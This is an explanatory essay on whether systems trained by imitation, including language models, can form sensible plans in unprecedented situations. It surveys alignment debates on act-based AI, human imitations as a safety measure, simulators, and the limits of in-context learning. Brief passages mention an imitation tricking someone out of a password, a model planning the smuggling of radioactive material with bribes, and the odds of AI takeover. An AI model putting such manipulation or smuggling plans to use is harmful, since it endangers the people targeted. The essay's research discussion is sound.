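# Can systems trained to imitate humans make sensible plans in situations with no precedent?

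## Imitation learning, mental simulation and what counts as a new situation

In imitation learning, a system learns to act from records of what an expert did. Engineers were using it to steer vehicles by the late 1980s, and the language models behind today's chatbots begin their training with a version of it, learning to predict how human-written text continues. Such a system can become very good at handling situations like those in its records, but researchers disagree about what it does in a situation with no precedent there. Some expect a good enough imitator to pick up the expert's ability to think through a new problem, while others expect it to learn what experts do in familiar cases and struggle elsewhere.

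The online guide *Recognition-Primed Decision Making* quotes the psychologists Klein and Calderwood's description of a fire commander who had to rescue a woman at a highway overpass. He first thought of using a Kingsley harness, but when he imagined attaching it from behind, he pictured the woman's back bending sharply and saw that the rescue would be dangerous. A Howd strap had the same problem. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves on ladders. He imagined that rescue a few times and gave the order.

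Suppose that nobody had ever used a ladder belt this way, and that a system had been trained on every earlier rescue the commander led to predict his next order from what he could see. At the overpass, it might predict the belt, or it might predict the harness because that is what he usually asks for. Its prediction depends on whether it also learned to do something like the mental simulation that led to his orders.

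### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a step-by-step record of what an expert saw and did. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded situation as the input and the expert's action as the correct output.

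The usual measure of fit is log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the expert did. Over a whole set of demonstrations it comes to

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\left(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $H$ is the number of steps in each (the horizon), and $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the situation and the expert's action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1 at that step. One that gave it 0.01 pays about 4.6, and one that ruled it out pays an infinite amount. With enough data, the cheapest policy is the one whose probabilities match the expert's own. If the commander orders the harness in seven out of ten rescues of some kind, the policy does best by giving the harness a probability of 0.7, whether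 or not it was the better tool.

The formula has no term for how the rescue turned out or for situations outside the demonstrations. Two policies that agree on every recorded rescue get the same score, even if one would order the belt at the overpass and the other would order the harness. So the loss alone doesn't determine what an imitator does in a new situation. That also depends on the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it, and which patterns that procedure finds first.

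The record also leaves out the mental rehearsal behind a decision. A log of the overpass rescue would show the order for a ladder belt, but not that the commander had imagined the woman's back bending. A system built by behaviour cloning is trained on the decision but not on the rehearsal, so it has to reach the same decision by whatever means it develops in training.

Language models fit the same scheme, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its situation is the prompt $x$ together with all the tokens so far, and its action is the next token. After each action the situation changes in the simplest possible way: the new token joins the end of the text. Putting this into the formula gives the standard training objective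 for language models,

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\left(a_h^i \mid x^i, a_1^i,\dots,a_{h-1}^i\right)$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the inner sum is the logarithm of the text's probability. A model trained to predict one token at a time is therefore also learning which whole texts people are likely to write, including texts that contain plans.

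Learning from text is harder than learning from the fire commander in one way and easier in another. The model imitates millions of writers of very uneven skill, most of whom were looking at things they didn't write down. But people often do write down their deliberations. A transcript in which the commander explains why he rejected the harness is also a demonstration, and it includes his mental rehearsal.

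A language model that has had only this training is a base model. Nearly every model the public uses has also gone through post-training, in which developers train it further on new examples, on human preferences between answers, or with reinforcement learning, where the system tries things and gets a reward for those that work. Training on example answers that experts wrote is still behaviour cloning, with a smaller and better set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning differs because it can strengthen a plan that no expert showed, provided the system happens to try it and the reward is high. So when a chatbot produces a clever plan for a strange situation, its success is weak evidence about what imitation alone can do, and a base model's success would be much better evidence.

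### Mental simulation

The commander at the overpass was using a method that experts seem to rely on often. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, reported on interviews with urban fire commanders about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of the typical response, and, if time allowed, imagined carrying it out to see what might go wrong. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or went on to the next most typical one. They rarely compared two options side by side. Klein's group also studied a forest fire in which managers planned to move crews along a key road until a staff member noticed that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across it. They closed the road before the fire reached it and used a less convenient one.

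These are people's own accounts of their thinking, and Klein concedes that the commanders may have been unreliable witnesses or may have compared options without being aware of it. Laboratory work gives firmer evidence that imagining does something that reasoning in words does not. In the best-known example, the water-pouring problem, two glasses of the same height are filled with water to the same level, but one is wide and the other narrow. If someone tips both at the same rate, which spills first?

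The wider glass spills first. When a glass is half full, water reaches the lip once its surface runs from there to the opposite bottom corner. This happens when the tangent of the tilt angle equals the glass's height divided by its width. A glass as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees, and one of the same height but half the width spills at about 63 degrees.

*Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews experiments in which people judged how far a glass must tilt before water starts to pour. People did very poorly when they answered from what they explicitly knew, but were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would pour. Their answers in the two conditions bore no systematic relation to each other, so they weren't relying on the same belief in both. The tilting also drew on more than a visual image.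 People who imagined molasses tilted the glass further, to allow for the slower liquid, and people who lay down and held the glass sideways could no longer do the task, apparently because they couldn't set aside the real pull of gravity.

It seems odd that a person can learn something new by tilting an imaginary glass, since she takes in no new information about water. In *Learning Through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020) define mental simulation as answering a question by imagining something and then evaluating what one has imagined. They argue that it is neither observation nor inference. Observation requires outside evidence. Inference, as they define it, requires some grasp of which premises support the conclusion. The person imagining the glasses lacks this, since she can't tell whether the width, the water level or something about her own hands produced the answer.

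Their explanation is that different parts of the mind hold information in different forms, and one part may not have access to what another holds. The motor system may hold a regularity about liquids and tilting that a person can use to pour a drink but can't put into words. Running the simulation produces an output, "the wide one spills first", that the person can use in speech and deliberate reasoning. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this representational extraction. By repeating the simulation with the glasses very full, then nearly empty, the person can find out which features matter, and over many runs a hunch they couldn't explain turns into something like an argument. In an example Hegarty describes, people who faced a row of interlocking gears began by imagining each gear turning, noticed that neighbours always turn opposite ways, and from then on just used that rule.

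The account applies fairly directly to machines. A network's weights could encode a regularity that is not explicit in any demonstration, and the network could apply it to a new problem if it also had a procedure for working out its consequences. Lombrozo later extended the idea to AI systems in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. These systems can also correct themselves and reach new conclusions without new outside input. The account doesn't imply that training on demonstrations will supply either the regularity or the procedure.

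Imitators shouldn't be held to a standard that people don't meet. In *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*, Kinberg and Levy collect evidence that people's intuitive predictions about simple physical events are often wrong, though the experiments don't always establish that people were using their imagination. Many people, including some with training in physics, expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. In one study they cite, people judged which of two colliding objects was heavier. When both objects were moving, people were right as much as 95% of the time in some conditions, but when one started at rest, their accuracy sometimes fell below 30%. A system that learned to simulate as people do would presumably inherit some of these errors, and log loss would reward it for reproducing them. For this question, a plan is "sensible" if a competent person might have made it, and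 such plans sometimes fail.

The idea that thinking works by running a model is much older than the experiments. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. The thinker translates events into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. For Craik, a model works in the same way as the thing it stands for, in the respects that matter at the time. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does. He added that any model must break down somewhere, since it differs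 from the thing it copies.

Machine-learning researchers now call a model that predicts how a situation changes after an action a world model. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, which Craik used as an example, imitates the tide, whereas a behaviour cloner would imitate the harbourmaster who announces it. It is an open question whether a system must contain a model of the sea to imitate the harbourmaster well enough.

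### Three kinds of novelty

To judge whether a situation is new for an imitator, it is useful to compare it with the training distribution, meaning the range of situations in its demonstrations and how often each occurs. Requiring an exact match would make almost every situation new, since no two fires burn alike and a prompt of a few sentences has usually never appeared before in exactly those words. A situation can fall outside the training range for quite different reasons, and what we can conclude from a failure depends on the reason.

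A system's own errors may lead it into a situation that its training data hardly covers. A driver who keeps to the lane produces hours of video from the middle of the road and almost none from the verge. A policy cloned from that driver steers slightly wrong, sees a view that is rare in the demonstrations, steers worse, and slowly leaves the road. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the same drift in language models, where small inaccuracies accumulate until the text no longer resembles anything in the training data. A grass verge would not puzzle a person, and a few recorded recoveries might fix the problem, so this kind of failure is weak evidence about whether an imitator can invent a plan.

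A situation may instead combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. In the overpass example, the commander knew about harnesses, belts, and how a body bends, and had only to work out how they would interact. Klein had expected fire commanders to rely on memories of similar fires, but they could rarely name one. Each incident had so many peculiarities that no past case matched all of it, though past cases sometimes helped with a part. Mental simulation suits this kind of novelty well because the planner knows how the parts behave and has to work out only what happens when they are combined. Hegarty reports a proposal by the psychologists Schwartz and Black that people turn to simulation when a situation is new to them and they have no adequate rule for it.

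Finally, a good plan may need a concept that the data do not contain. If a system trained on every fire report written before 1890 had to direct crews at a burning nuclear reactor, it might combine the reports' information on smoke, heat and falling roofs with great skill. It could still send men onto the roof to shovel debris, because the reports contain no information about debris that can kill people weeks later, even if they never touch it. Running more simulations won't help much if they leave out radiation.

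The border between new combinations and missing concepts is blurred. A writer in 1890 who knew about poisons and knew that light passes through glass could have combined these ideas to imagine a poison that shines through walls. It is harder to have a reason to believe that such a poison is present at this particular fire. The evidence would have to come from the fire itself, perhaps from crews falling sick in a pattern that smoke doesn't explain, and the system would need some way to learn from that evidence.

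## The case that predicting an expert includes predicting how the expert plans

The fire commander at the overpass ordered a ladder belt because he had imagined the harness bending the woman's back. A list of his habits would predict most of his orders, but it would fail in the rescues where imagining the result changed his mind. On the optimistic view of imitation, a system with enough capacity and enough varied demonstrations will learn to imagine results as he does, or to do something equivalent, because that process produces his orders. Unlike a list of habits, the process can also be applied to situations nobody has recorded, so a system that had learned it might order the belt at the overpass without having seen a similar rescue.

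The more often the procedure changes what the expert does, the more strongly training favours learning it. Suppose the commander orders the harness in nine rescues out of ten, and in the tenth his rehearsal leads him to order a belt instead. A policy based only on these frequencies has an average log loss of about 0.33 per rescue. A policy that can work out which rescues are the exceptions has a loss close to zero, so learning to rehearse would improve its predictions a lot. If rehearsal changes only one order in a thousand, the frequency-based policy's loss is already down to about 0.008, and training may never produce a better one. The view is therefore most plausible for large, varied collections of demonstrations by experts who often had to stop and think.

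### Redesigning the warehouse

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended imitation along these lines in *Research directions in AI control*. He favoured "act-based" systems, which at each step try to do what their user would do or approve of, over "goal-directed" systems, which pursue an outcome by whatever steps lead to it. He thought engineers could start work on act-based systems with existing techniques, and he listed imitating human behaviour among the most promising directions.

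A critic answered with the example of an Amazon warehouse. Running one involves bringing workers and crates of goods together, moving items from the crates to order boxes, and organising the building so that all this costs as little as possible. Robots already did the carrying. Imitation seemed well suited to moving the items, since a robot with eyes and hands about as good as a person's could do it in much the same way. But the critic saw organising the building as a matter of cost functions, models, simulation, calculation and listing possibilities, and doubted that "interpolative" systems, which fill in between cases they have seen, could do it. Imitation might then replace the workers without replacing the person who designs their work. The critic also thought that the opportunity and the danger of AI both come from its ability to extrapolate beyond the cases it has seen.

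Christiano replied that imitation doesn't clearly make it harder to generalise. In an unfamiliar domain, a reinforcement learner has to work out what behaviour will earn reward, while an imitator has to work out what the expert would do or approve of. He thought these questions were similarly difficult and that engineers could use the same algorithmic ingredients for both. He also argued that a system can use models and simulation to produce the action an expert would take, just as it can use them to earn reward. Someone might object that something must guide the modelling and simulation, but Christiano expected that objection to restart the same discussion a level lower, about whether a system can learn the guidance by imitation.

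The critic was right about the techniques, but how engineers train a system doesn't settle what it can compute. To predict the layout a good planner would draw for an oddly shaped building, a network may have to estimate walking distances. If it does, it is calculating a quantity that planners try to minimize, even though its training objective doesn't include that quantity.

The comparison with reward-seekers is a weaker argument. If an imitator and a reinforcement learner face equally hard questions, the imitator is no worse placed, but both could fail. The critic could accept the comparison and conclude that neither will redesign a warehouse without practice on warehouses. The comparison also holds only when the systems first meet the new situation. After that, a reinforcement learner can try a layout, see what it costs and adjust, while a pure imitator gets no new training signal unless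 an expert demonstrates what to do. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that imitators can match the learning people do over weeks and months. A goal may also apply in more situations than a pattern of behaviour does. "Ship every order as cheaply as possible" still makes sense in a warehouse full of flying robots, where it is much less clear what the old planner would have done. The imitator does have one advantage, because its demonstrations contain good layouts that a reinforcement learner starting from nothing would have to find by trial and error.

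### When the imitator is weaker than the expert

All of this assumes that the imitator can do what the expert does. Christiano thought that in practice it often couldn't. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he discusses a training scheme that the computer scientists Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. It uses a classifier, a program that tries to tell the human expert's behaviour from the learning algorithm's. The classifier finds a rule that separates the expert from every strategy the algorithm has produced so far, the algorithm searches for a strategy that the classifier would label as the expert's, and the cycle repeats.

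Suppose they are playing a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, and Arthur can't learn to do that. Eva may decide that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then goes after stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score some other way. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that Hugh adapt: Hugh still does the task, but tries to do it in a way that Eva mistakes for Arthur's. Hugh stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another rule, and this repeats until Hugh is demonstrating something Arthur can copy.

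Christiano says this back-and-forth is necessary only for learners too weak to "see where this is going". Learners that can find human-like ways to do novel tasks wouldn't need the extra demonstrations. But this assumes the ability in dispute without showing that training on demonstrations produces it. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also accepts that systems unable to generalise across domains will need separate data for each.

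*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* also concedes that learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the goal directly, though Christiano didn't expect this problem to get radically worse as AI improves. The concession fits poorly with his reply about the warehouse, because if copying a person's way of doing something is harder than doing it, the imitator's question may be the harder one.

*Against mimicry* gives an example where imitation goes wrong. A human shows a robot how to stack some blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time, because the human fails that way in 5% of trials but never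 takes ten seconds to stack the blocks.

Log loss leads to the same result. If we assume the robot has a tiny, fixed chance of a three-second stack, so that the loss stays finite, it can reduce the loss only on trials where the human fails. It therefore does best to put all its remaining probability on failing. A slow, successful stack is the behaviour we want, but it would not reduce the loss because it never appears in the demonstrations.

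This robot is limited by its physical speed, but something similar could happen with plans. A model too weak to follow the commander's reasoning might be able to reach a decent plan by a cruder method of its own. If no expert reasons that way, log loss doesn't reward the model for using that method, though it does reward reproducing the commander's phrasing and occasional mistakes.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen replied to the blocks example in the comments under his own post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He didn't see why a good approximation to optimal sequence prediction would fall short. He said the imitator could fail as the robot does if it had too few samples or a bad approximation, but that it would learn to do everything a human can do that it "can" learn. He answered the complaint that we really want the robot to solve the task by calling it a wish for safe general AI. He agreed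 that a more capable system would be better than an imitator if people could establish that it was safe.

His reply works for learners that are short of data, since more demonstrations would help them. But even after watching a million more trials, the robot would still score best by failing, so the objective doesn't teach it to stack blocks, although it could learn to. How much this matters depends on how far the learner falls short of the expert. Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of attempts to imitate a human with many AI helpers, whose combined abilities would be very hard to match. A large network imitating one unaided fire commander might fall only slightly short.

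### A household of imitators

Cohen asked in a post whether human imitations, running faster than people and in large numbers, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. To make them, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and record what they typed. A learning system would then find the most probable policy given the record, and its operators would freeze that policy. Cohen assumed unlimited computation and a set of candidate policies that included the true one. Under those assumptions, the predictions provably approach the household's probabilities, though people dispute how safe a real version would be.

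In the post's discussion, Cohen also concluded that an imitator's modeling task is about as hard as a reinforcement learner's. A reinforcement learner has to model the world, including the people in it. An imitator has to model a household of people, and because they act on beliefs about the world, it has to model those beliefs too. For example, to predict the commander's order at the overpass, a system has to model how he thinks a body bends in a harness. This argument gives a reason for the parity that Christiano had claimed in the warehouse exchange.

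The alignment writer Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that this picture is second-hand. To trick a particular person into giving up a password, an imitation would rely on its model of a human trainer's model of that person. An ideal reinforcement learner would model the target directly and could try out different tricks on the model. Cohen agreed that the reinforcement learner would do much better, but thought human-level performance would be enough for his purposes. This concession matters little if a sensible plan is one that a competent person might have made. Wei Dai suggested giving the imitations a separate predictor of the world on which to test possible actions, and Cohen was happy to put a second computer in the house for this. The imitations would still have to know which actions to test.

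Wei Dai worried mainly that an imitation accurate enough to be safe was a much smaller target than human-level AI, and required more specific and expensive data. A goal-seeking system can model people roughly wherever a rough model is enough, but he thought an imitator would have to model them in full, whatever its makers wanted it for. He asked how anyone would direct an imitator's computing power towards a person's values and strategic reasoning, and away from biases caused by quirks of physiology or by an image that happens to stir an old memory. He thought a reinforcement learner would learn for itself where to direct its computing power, and suggested that this was why such systems had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

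Cohen answered that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will face, whereas a planner also has to consider how they would respond to plans it never carries out. He expected an imperfect imitation to get the person's quirks wrong first, because the task and the person's approach to it determine most of what the person does. In video games, he said, a system can model the other players with little extra work by assuming that they play as it does. He agreed there was probably some waste of the kind Wei Dai described, but thought it was small.

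The loss function favours Wei Dai on this point. A comment under Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it can name the country, but the loss function gives the word "rainy" equal weight. The commenter added that GPT-4 nevertheless rivals people at the things they care about. GPT-4's post-training makes it an imperfect example, but its performance suggests that training can work despite a lot of waste if developers have enough data and computing power.

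A commenter under Cohen's post raised another problem, which more money would less obviously help with. An imitation running on a computer would have to plan for a situation in which it can copy itself, can think faster with more hardware, and can't be hugged, and no household has demonstrated planning under those conditions. The commenter suspected that people who expect human imitations to cope are picturing uploads, which are imitations designed to model human thought realistically and not just predictively.

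The objection exposes a gap in Cohen's argument. An imitator may need to model the household's beliefs about the world, but only those that affect the recorded answers. Cohen's replies depend on training data that covers a wide range of situations. He said that if none of the tasks involved conversation, the imitation might fail to act like a person when asked about its childhood, but people could collect data close enough to the tasks they cared about. He also took back an early suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook, after Wei Dai pointed out that the humans supplying the training data couldn't see everything that a much faster imitation had seen.

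### Running text forward

A language model imitates a great many people. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that the usual words for AI systems, such as "agent" and "oracle", don't fit language models well. When a program keeps picking the next token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text, the situation the text describes moves forward in time. Janus therefore calls the model a simulator and the people and things in the text simulacra.

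A language model can continue a story about a villain and the detective who catches him without having the aims of either, just as the laws of physics govern people with goals but have no goals themselves. The model can also produce a foolish plan because the text so far suggests that a fool is planning, so one bad plan doesn't tell us much about what it would produce from a different prompt.

janus accepts that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is a case of behaviour cloning, but thinks the term makes people imagine a copy of a single demonstrator. Most prompts that lead to coherent text never occurred in training. Words combine in regular ways, and a system that has learned how can continue descriptions of situations nobody has written about, much as the laws of physics apply to arrangements of matter that have never existed. This is a good argument about new combinations of familiar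 things. It gives much less reason to expect a missing concept to appear, since a model can't infer a regularity that has left no trace in its text.

According to janus, imitators also aren't limited to what their best demonstrator could do. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from records of attempts at a task and the rewards they earned. Users can ask it for an attempt with a high reward, and janus says this gives excellent results even when the recorded attempts were random. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about chess. If game records give the winner before the moves, a user can ask a good enough predictor for a game that White wins. So although log loss has no term for how a rescue turned out, users can ask for a plan that worked if reports mention the outcome, provided the model has learned what makes plans work.

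*Simulators* also describes GPT planning a smuggler's journey across four African borders with a bucket of radioactive material, including whom to bribe and how to get a visa. This is weak evidence because the essay includes no transcript or assessment of the plan, and because the scenario, though a new combination, is made up of elements common in thrillers.

The essay acknowledges that many different "laws" may fit a simulator's training data equally well and diverge elsewhere, just as the two policies agree on every recorded rescue but differ in other situations. A simulator that has learned the wrong law will keep producing text, but the events it describes will drift away from what would really happen. Which law a network has learned is an empirical question, and researchers have begun examining trained models to answer it.

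In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic defend an updated version of janus's view. They argue that accurate prediction requires "rich cognitive patterns". To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to understand how to multiply. To finish a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. They think post-training mainly refines one character the model has already learned to simulate, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model expresses less confidence that this will remain true as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

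A model must multiply to predict the answers to all such sums perfectly. A weaker model can still predict, without multiplying, that the answer ends in 6 and is a little under ten thousand. Similarly, a model can predict much of a fire commander's next sentence from the way commanders talk, without working out the plan.

Even a perfect predictor of an expert might not think as the expert does. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's writer only had to multiply, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factorise the product, which is far harder. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do. His argument removes one supposed limit on what predictors can learn, but it also weakens the inference from "this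 system predicts a planner" to "this system plans the way the planner does".

Christiano agreed about the limit but thought an important question remained open for real models. A model might do its most useful thinking before it predicts a person's words, in order to get them right, or it might do that thinking by predicting the steps a person would write down. He proposed a way to test the optimistic view. Researchers would ask a model to predict how a news story will end, then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the reasoning gives better answers, the model has copied useful steps from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added a reason to expect some copying. No real system has the resources to do everything its loss would ideally reward, and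 the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produces them. Presumably the same is sometimes true of plans.

A model can copy the steps only if its training data include them. *Process vs. Product*, which takes GPT-4 as its example, objects that developers show models finished books and not the writing and editing that produced them. That is true of much published text, but forum arguments, worked solutions and interviews do record some of the process. janus warns against asking a model for an article from the future that solves a hard problem, because a finished article rarely presents ideas in the order someone would need to work them out. A model that continues a finished report on the overpass rescue may have to name the ladder belt in its first line. If it continues a transcript of the commander thinking aloud, it can first write that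 the harness would bend the woman's back, and then use that sentence to predict his order.

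## The case that new plans need search or further learning

The commander's thinking at the overpass can't have taken long, and he could have said all of it aloud. Even sceptics about imitation can accept that a model might reproduce thinking like that. They doubt that it could produce plans that rest on ideas nobody has had yet, or on an understanding that takes a person months to build. They think such plans come from search or learning after the demonstrations end, and that a system trained only on demonstrations has no obvious way to do either.

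### A post from 2050

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in 2022. People had suggested speeding up AI safety work by having a language model imitate safety researchers, for example by asking it for a post that Wentworth would write in 2050. Wentworth thought this was the best of the "dumb" ideas for making AI safe, since the imitations should do no worse than the researchers themselves. But such a post would be useful only if it contained something researchers haven't yet worked out, and in that case the training data would contain nothing like it.

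He proposed measuring the distance from the data in bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose that one in 32 of the plans people would write for a certain fire would work. Picking out a working plan takes five halvings, from 32 to 16 and so on down to one, so it takes five bits. In general, a result that would otherwise turn up with probability $p$ takes

$$b = -\log_2 p$$

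bits, and a one-in-a-million plan takes about 20. Wentworth applied this to humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover by AI. If the chance is one in 32, success takes five bits, and imitated researchers might supply them. If it is one in a million, he thought the lucky futures would mostly be freakish ones, in which an asteroid strikes or nations destroy each other first, and few of those contain researchers quietly finishing their work. He called the number of bits a direct measure of how far beyond its data a model has to generalise.

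A commenter objected that an improbable request needn't be a hard one. A prompt could list the weather for 30 days, with rain on the 14th, sun on the 15th, and so on. If wet and dry days are equally likely, the exact sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits, yet a model can continue it easily because every step is ordinary. Another objection was that ten coins lying heads up are a one-in-1,024 event if they were tossed, but not if someone laid them out. These objections seem right. Bits measure how many alternatives a plan has to beat, not how unfamiliar its ideas are. If the commander ordered a ladder belt in one rescue out of a thousand, the order amounted to about ten bits, but he found it by imagining three rescues.

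Someone else suggested asking the model for a post by a researcher who had spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly place. Wentworth answered that people in our world wrote all the training text, including the fiction, so the model would produce what a present-day author imagines such a researcher writing rather than what the researcher would have discovered. This point is stronger than the one about bits, though it assumes that the model can't do the research while it writes.

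Other commenters wanted to stay closer to the data. One proposed running imitations of today's researchers, having them criticise their own ideas, and passing the promising ones to people. Another proposed imitating a researcher who repeatedly wakes up on the same morning, with no memory of the earlier rounds but with written notes of all the work so far. No single imitation has to go far from the data, but the notes have to contain everything the earlier ones learned.

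### Copying a learner

Steven Byrnes doubts that notes can do this. In March 2026 he argued that imitation can copy what a learner knows at one moment but not how it keeps learning. His examples are the Deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and reward, and AlphaZero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Each has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently changing its weights so that later moves will be better. Byrnes calls this "real" continual learning, meaning lasting improvement that continues as long as the system runs, and he thinks human brains do something similar. He argues that no set of notebooks would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert.

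Suppose engineers record a Deep Q-network as it learns to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. The engineers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the Deep Q-network's moves. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the most likely next move.

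Byrnes expects the transformer to play about as well as the network did at the stages in the transformer's training data. He doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the network would have, until it plays in ways that appear nowhere in the recording. The network stores each improvement in its weights, and the next improvement builds on it. The frozen transformer has only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input, and it would have to use them to work out what the network's weights would become after millions of updates. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do that is to carry out the updates, which means running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

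He concedes that an ideal predictor would succeed. It would consider every program a computer could run, including the Deep Q-network with its rule for changing weights, and enough data would identify that program. No real computer can do this. Training a transformer searches only the far smaller set of computations that a transformer can perform in a forward pass, a single run through the network from input to output. The search ends with whichever of these comes closest to the Deep Q-network.

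So the argument doesn't depend on imitation being the training objective. A commenter said the limit belongs to transformers and would apply equally to one trained by reinforcement learning, and Byrnes agrees that his reasoning covers both. If he is right, a chatbot with frozen weights has the same problem however its developers trained it.

His claim also has limits. He accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning from the text in front of it, and thinks future models might match what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, though not in a century. He also thinks combining familiar things takes no further learning, since anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a football stadium full of rabbits. The overpass rescue combined familiar things too, so nothing he says rules out an imitator that orders the belt.

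Another commenter suspected that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that can do eight hours of skilled programming. The commenter's reason was that a person doing that work has to learn their way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do it without learning anything new. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because after almost any success he can say that the necessary concepts were already in the training data.

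Several groups have trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learners and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes proposes one test of this claim. He would cut the history off well before the reinforcement learner, the teacher, reached its best scores, then see whether the transformer, the student, keeps improving past anything in the recording. Improving faster than the teacher isn't enough, because the student may only have learned about the task. If you watch a friend take an hour to find the weak point of a video-game boss, you may beat it on your second try without having learned anything about how to learn. Byrnes had read three such papers and found none that passed.

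One reader tried something similar on a very small scale, training a recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The demonstrations were 50 steps long, but the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This shows that a network with fixed weights can continue learning beyond the length of its demonstrations. But the rule only requires storing a count of tries and an average payout for each machine, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute over whether activations can hold a new field of knowledge.

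### The unread textbook

In Byrnes's second thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. The model would have to rely on in-context learning, using new information in the prompt without changing its weights. Byrnes asks whether it could answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly and take the ideas further, and he firmly predicts that it couldn't.

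A typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. It might use an elementary matrix to relate a matrix to a row operation, which is "gobbledygook" to a reader who knows none of these terms. The sentence starts to make sense to a student after some weeks of study, because her brain has changed. The model's weights stay the same even after it has written a thousand pages of notes. If the student could send her notes back to herself on the first day, she would still need weeks of study. Byrnes expects the model to fail even with the notes that Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix.

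The technical part of the argument is that a forward pass limits how many steps of thought can follow one another. A transformer is a stack of layers. At each place in the text, a layer can use what lower layers computed there and at earlier places, but not what higher layers computed. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be, however much the model computes in parallel. For example, to understand an eigenvector, a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, the model first needs some grasp of what a matrix is and then of multiplying by one.

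A commenter replied that writing removes this limit. Each time the model writes a token, the result of its top layer goes back in at the bottom, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can chain up to roughly $L \times T$ steps. The model could write itself a good explanation of matrices. It also stores intermediate results for the text so far and looks them up later. The commenter thought the results stored for that explanation might include a usable representation of "matrix", which would then serve the same purpose as changed weights.

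Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more text to read. For each new token, the model has to process the books and the notes together in one pass, with the same weights as before. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra. Another commenter added that much information is lost between passes. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits forward, whereas the layers that produced it used thousands of numbers.

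Neither of them has established the step their argument needs. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, networks of limited depth can't solve some planning problems in a single pass, and theorists have shown that written reasoning extends what transformers can compute. But a pass only has to produce one useful token, not contain a whole understanding of linear algebra, and many useful tokens, such as the next entry in a matrix product, don't require the concept of an eigenvector. Byrnes would call this following instructions without understanding. He grants that it is possible in principle, but doesn't prove that it can't produce new mathematics.

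The commenter showed that the route through writing is possible, but not that training on demonstrations would lead a model to use it. They thought current models were bad at forming such representations, and they weren't sure that pretraining would build the machinery to do it, though they hoped reinforcement learning would. The commenter therefore concedes much of Byrnes's argument about pure imitators.

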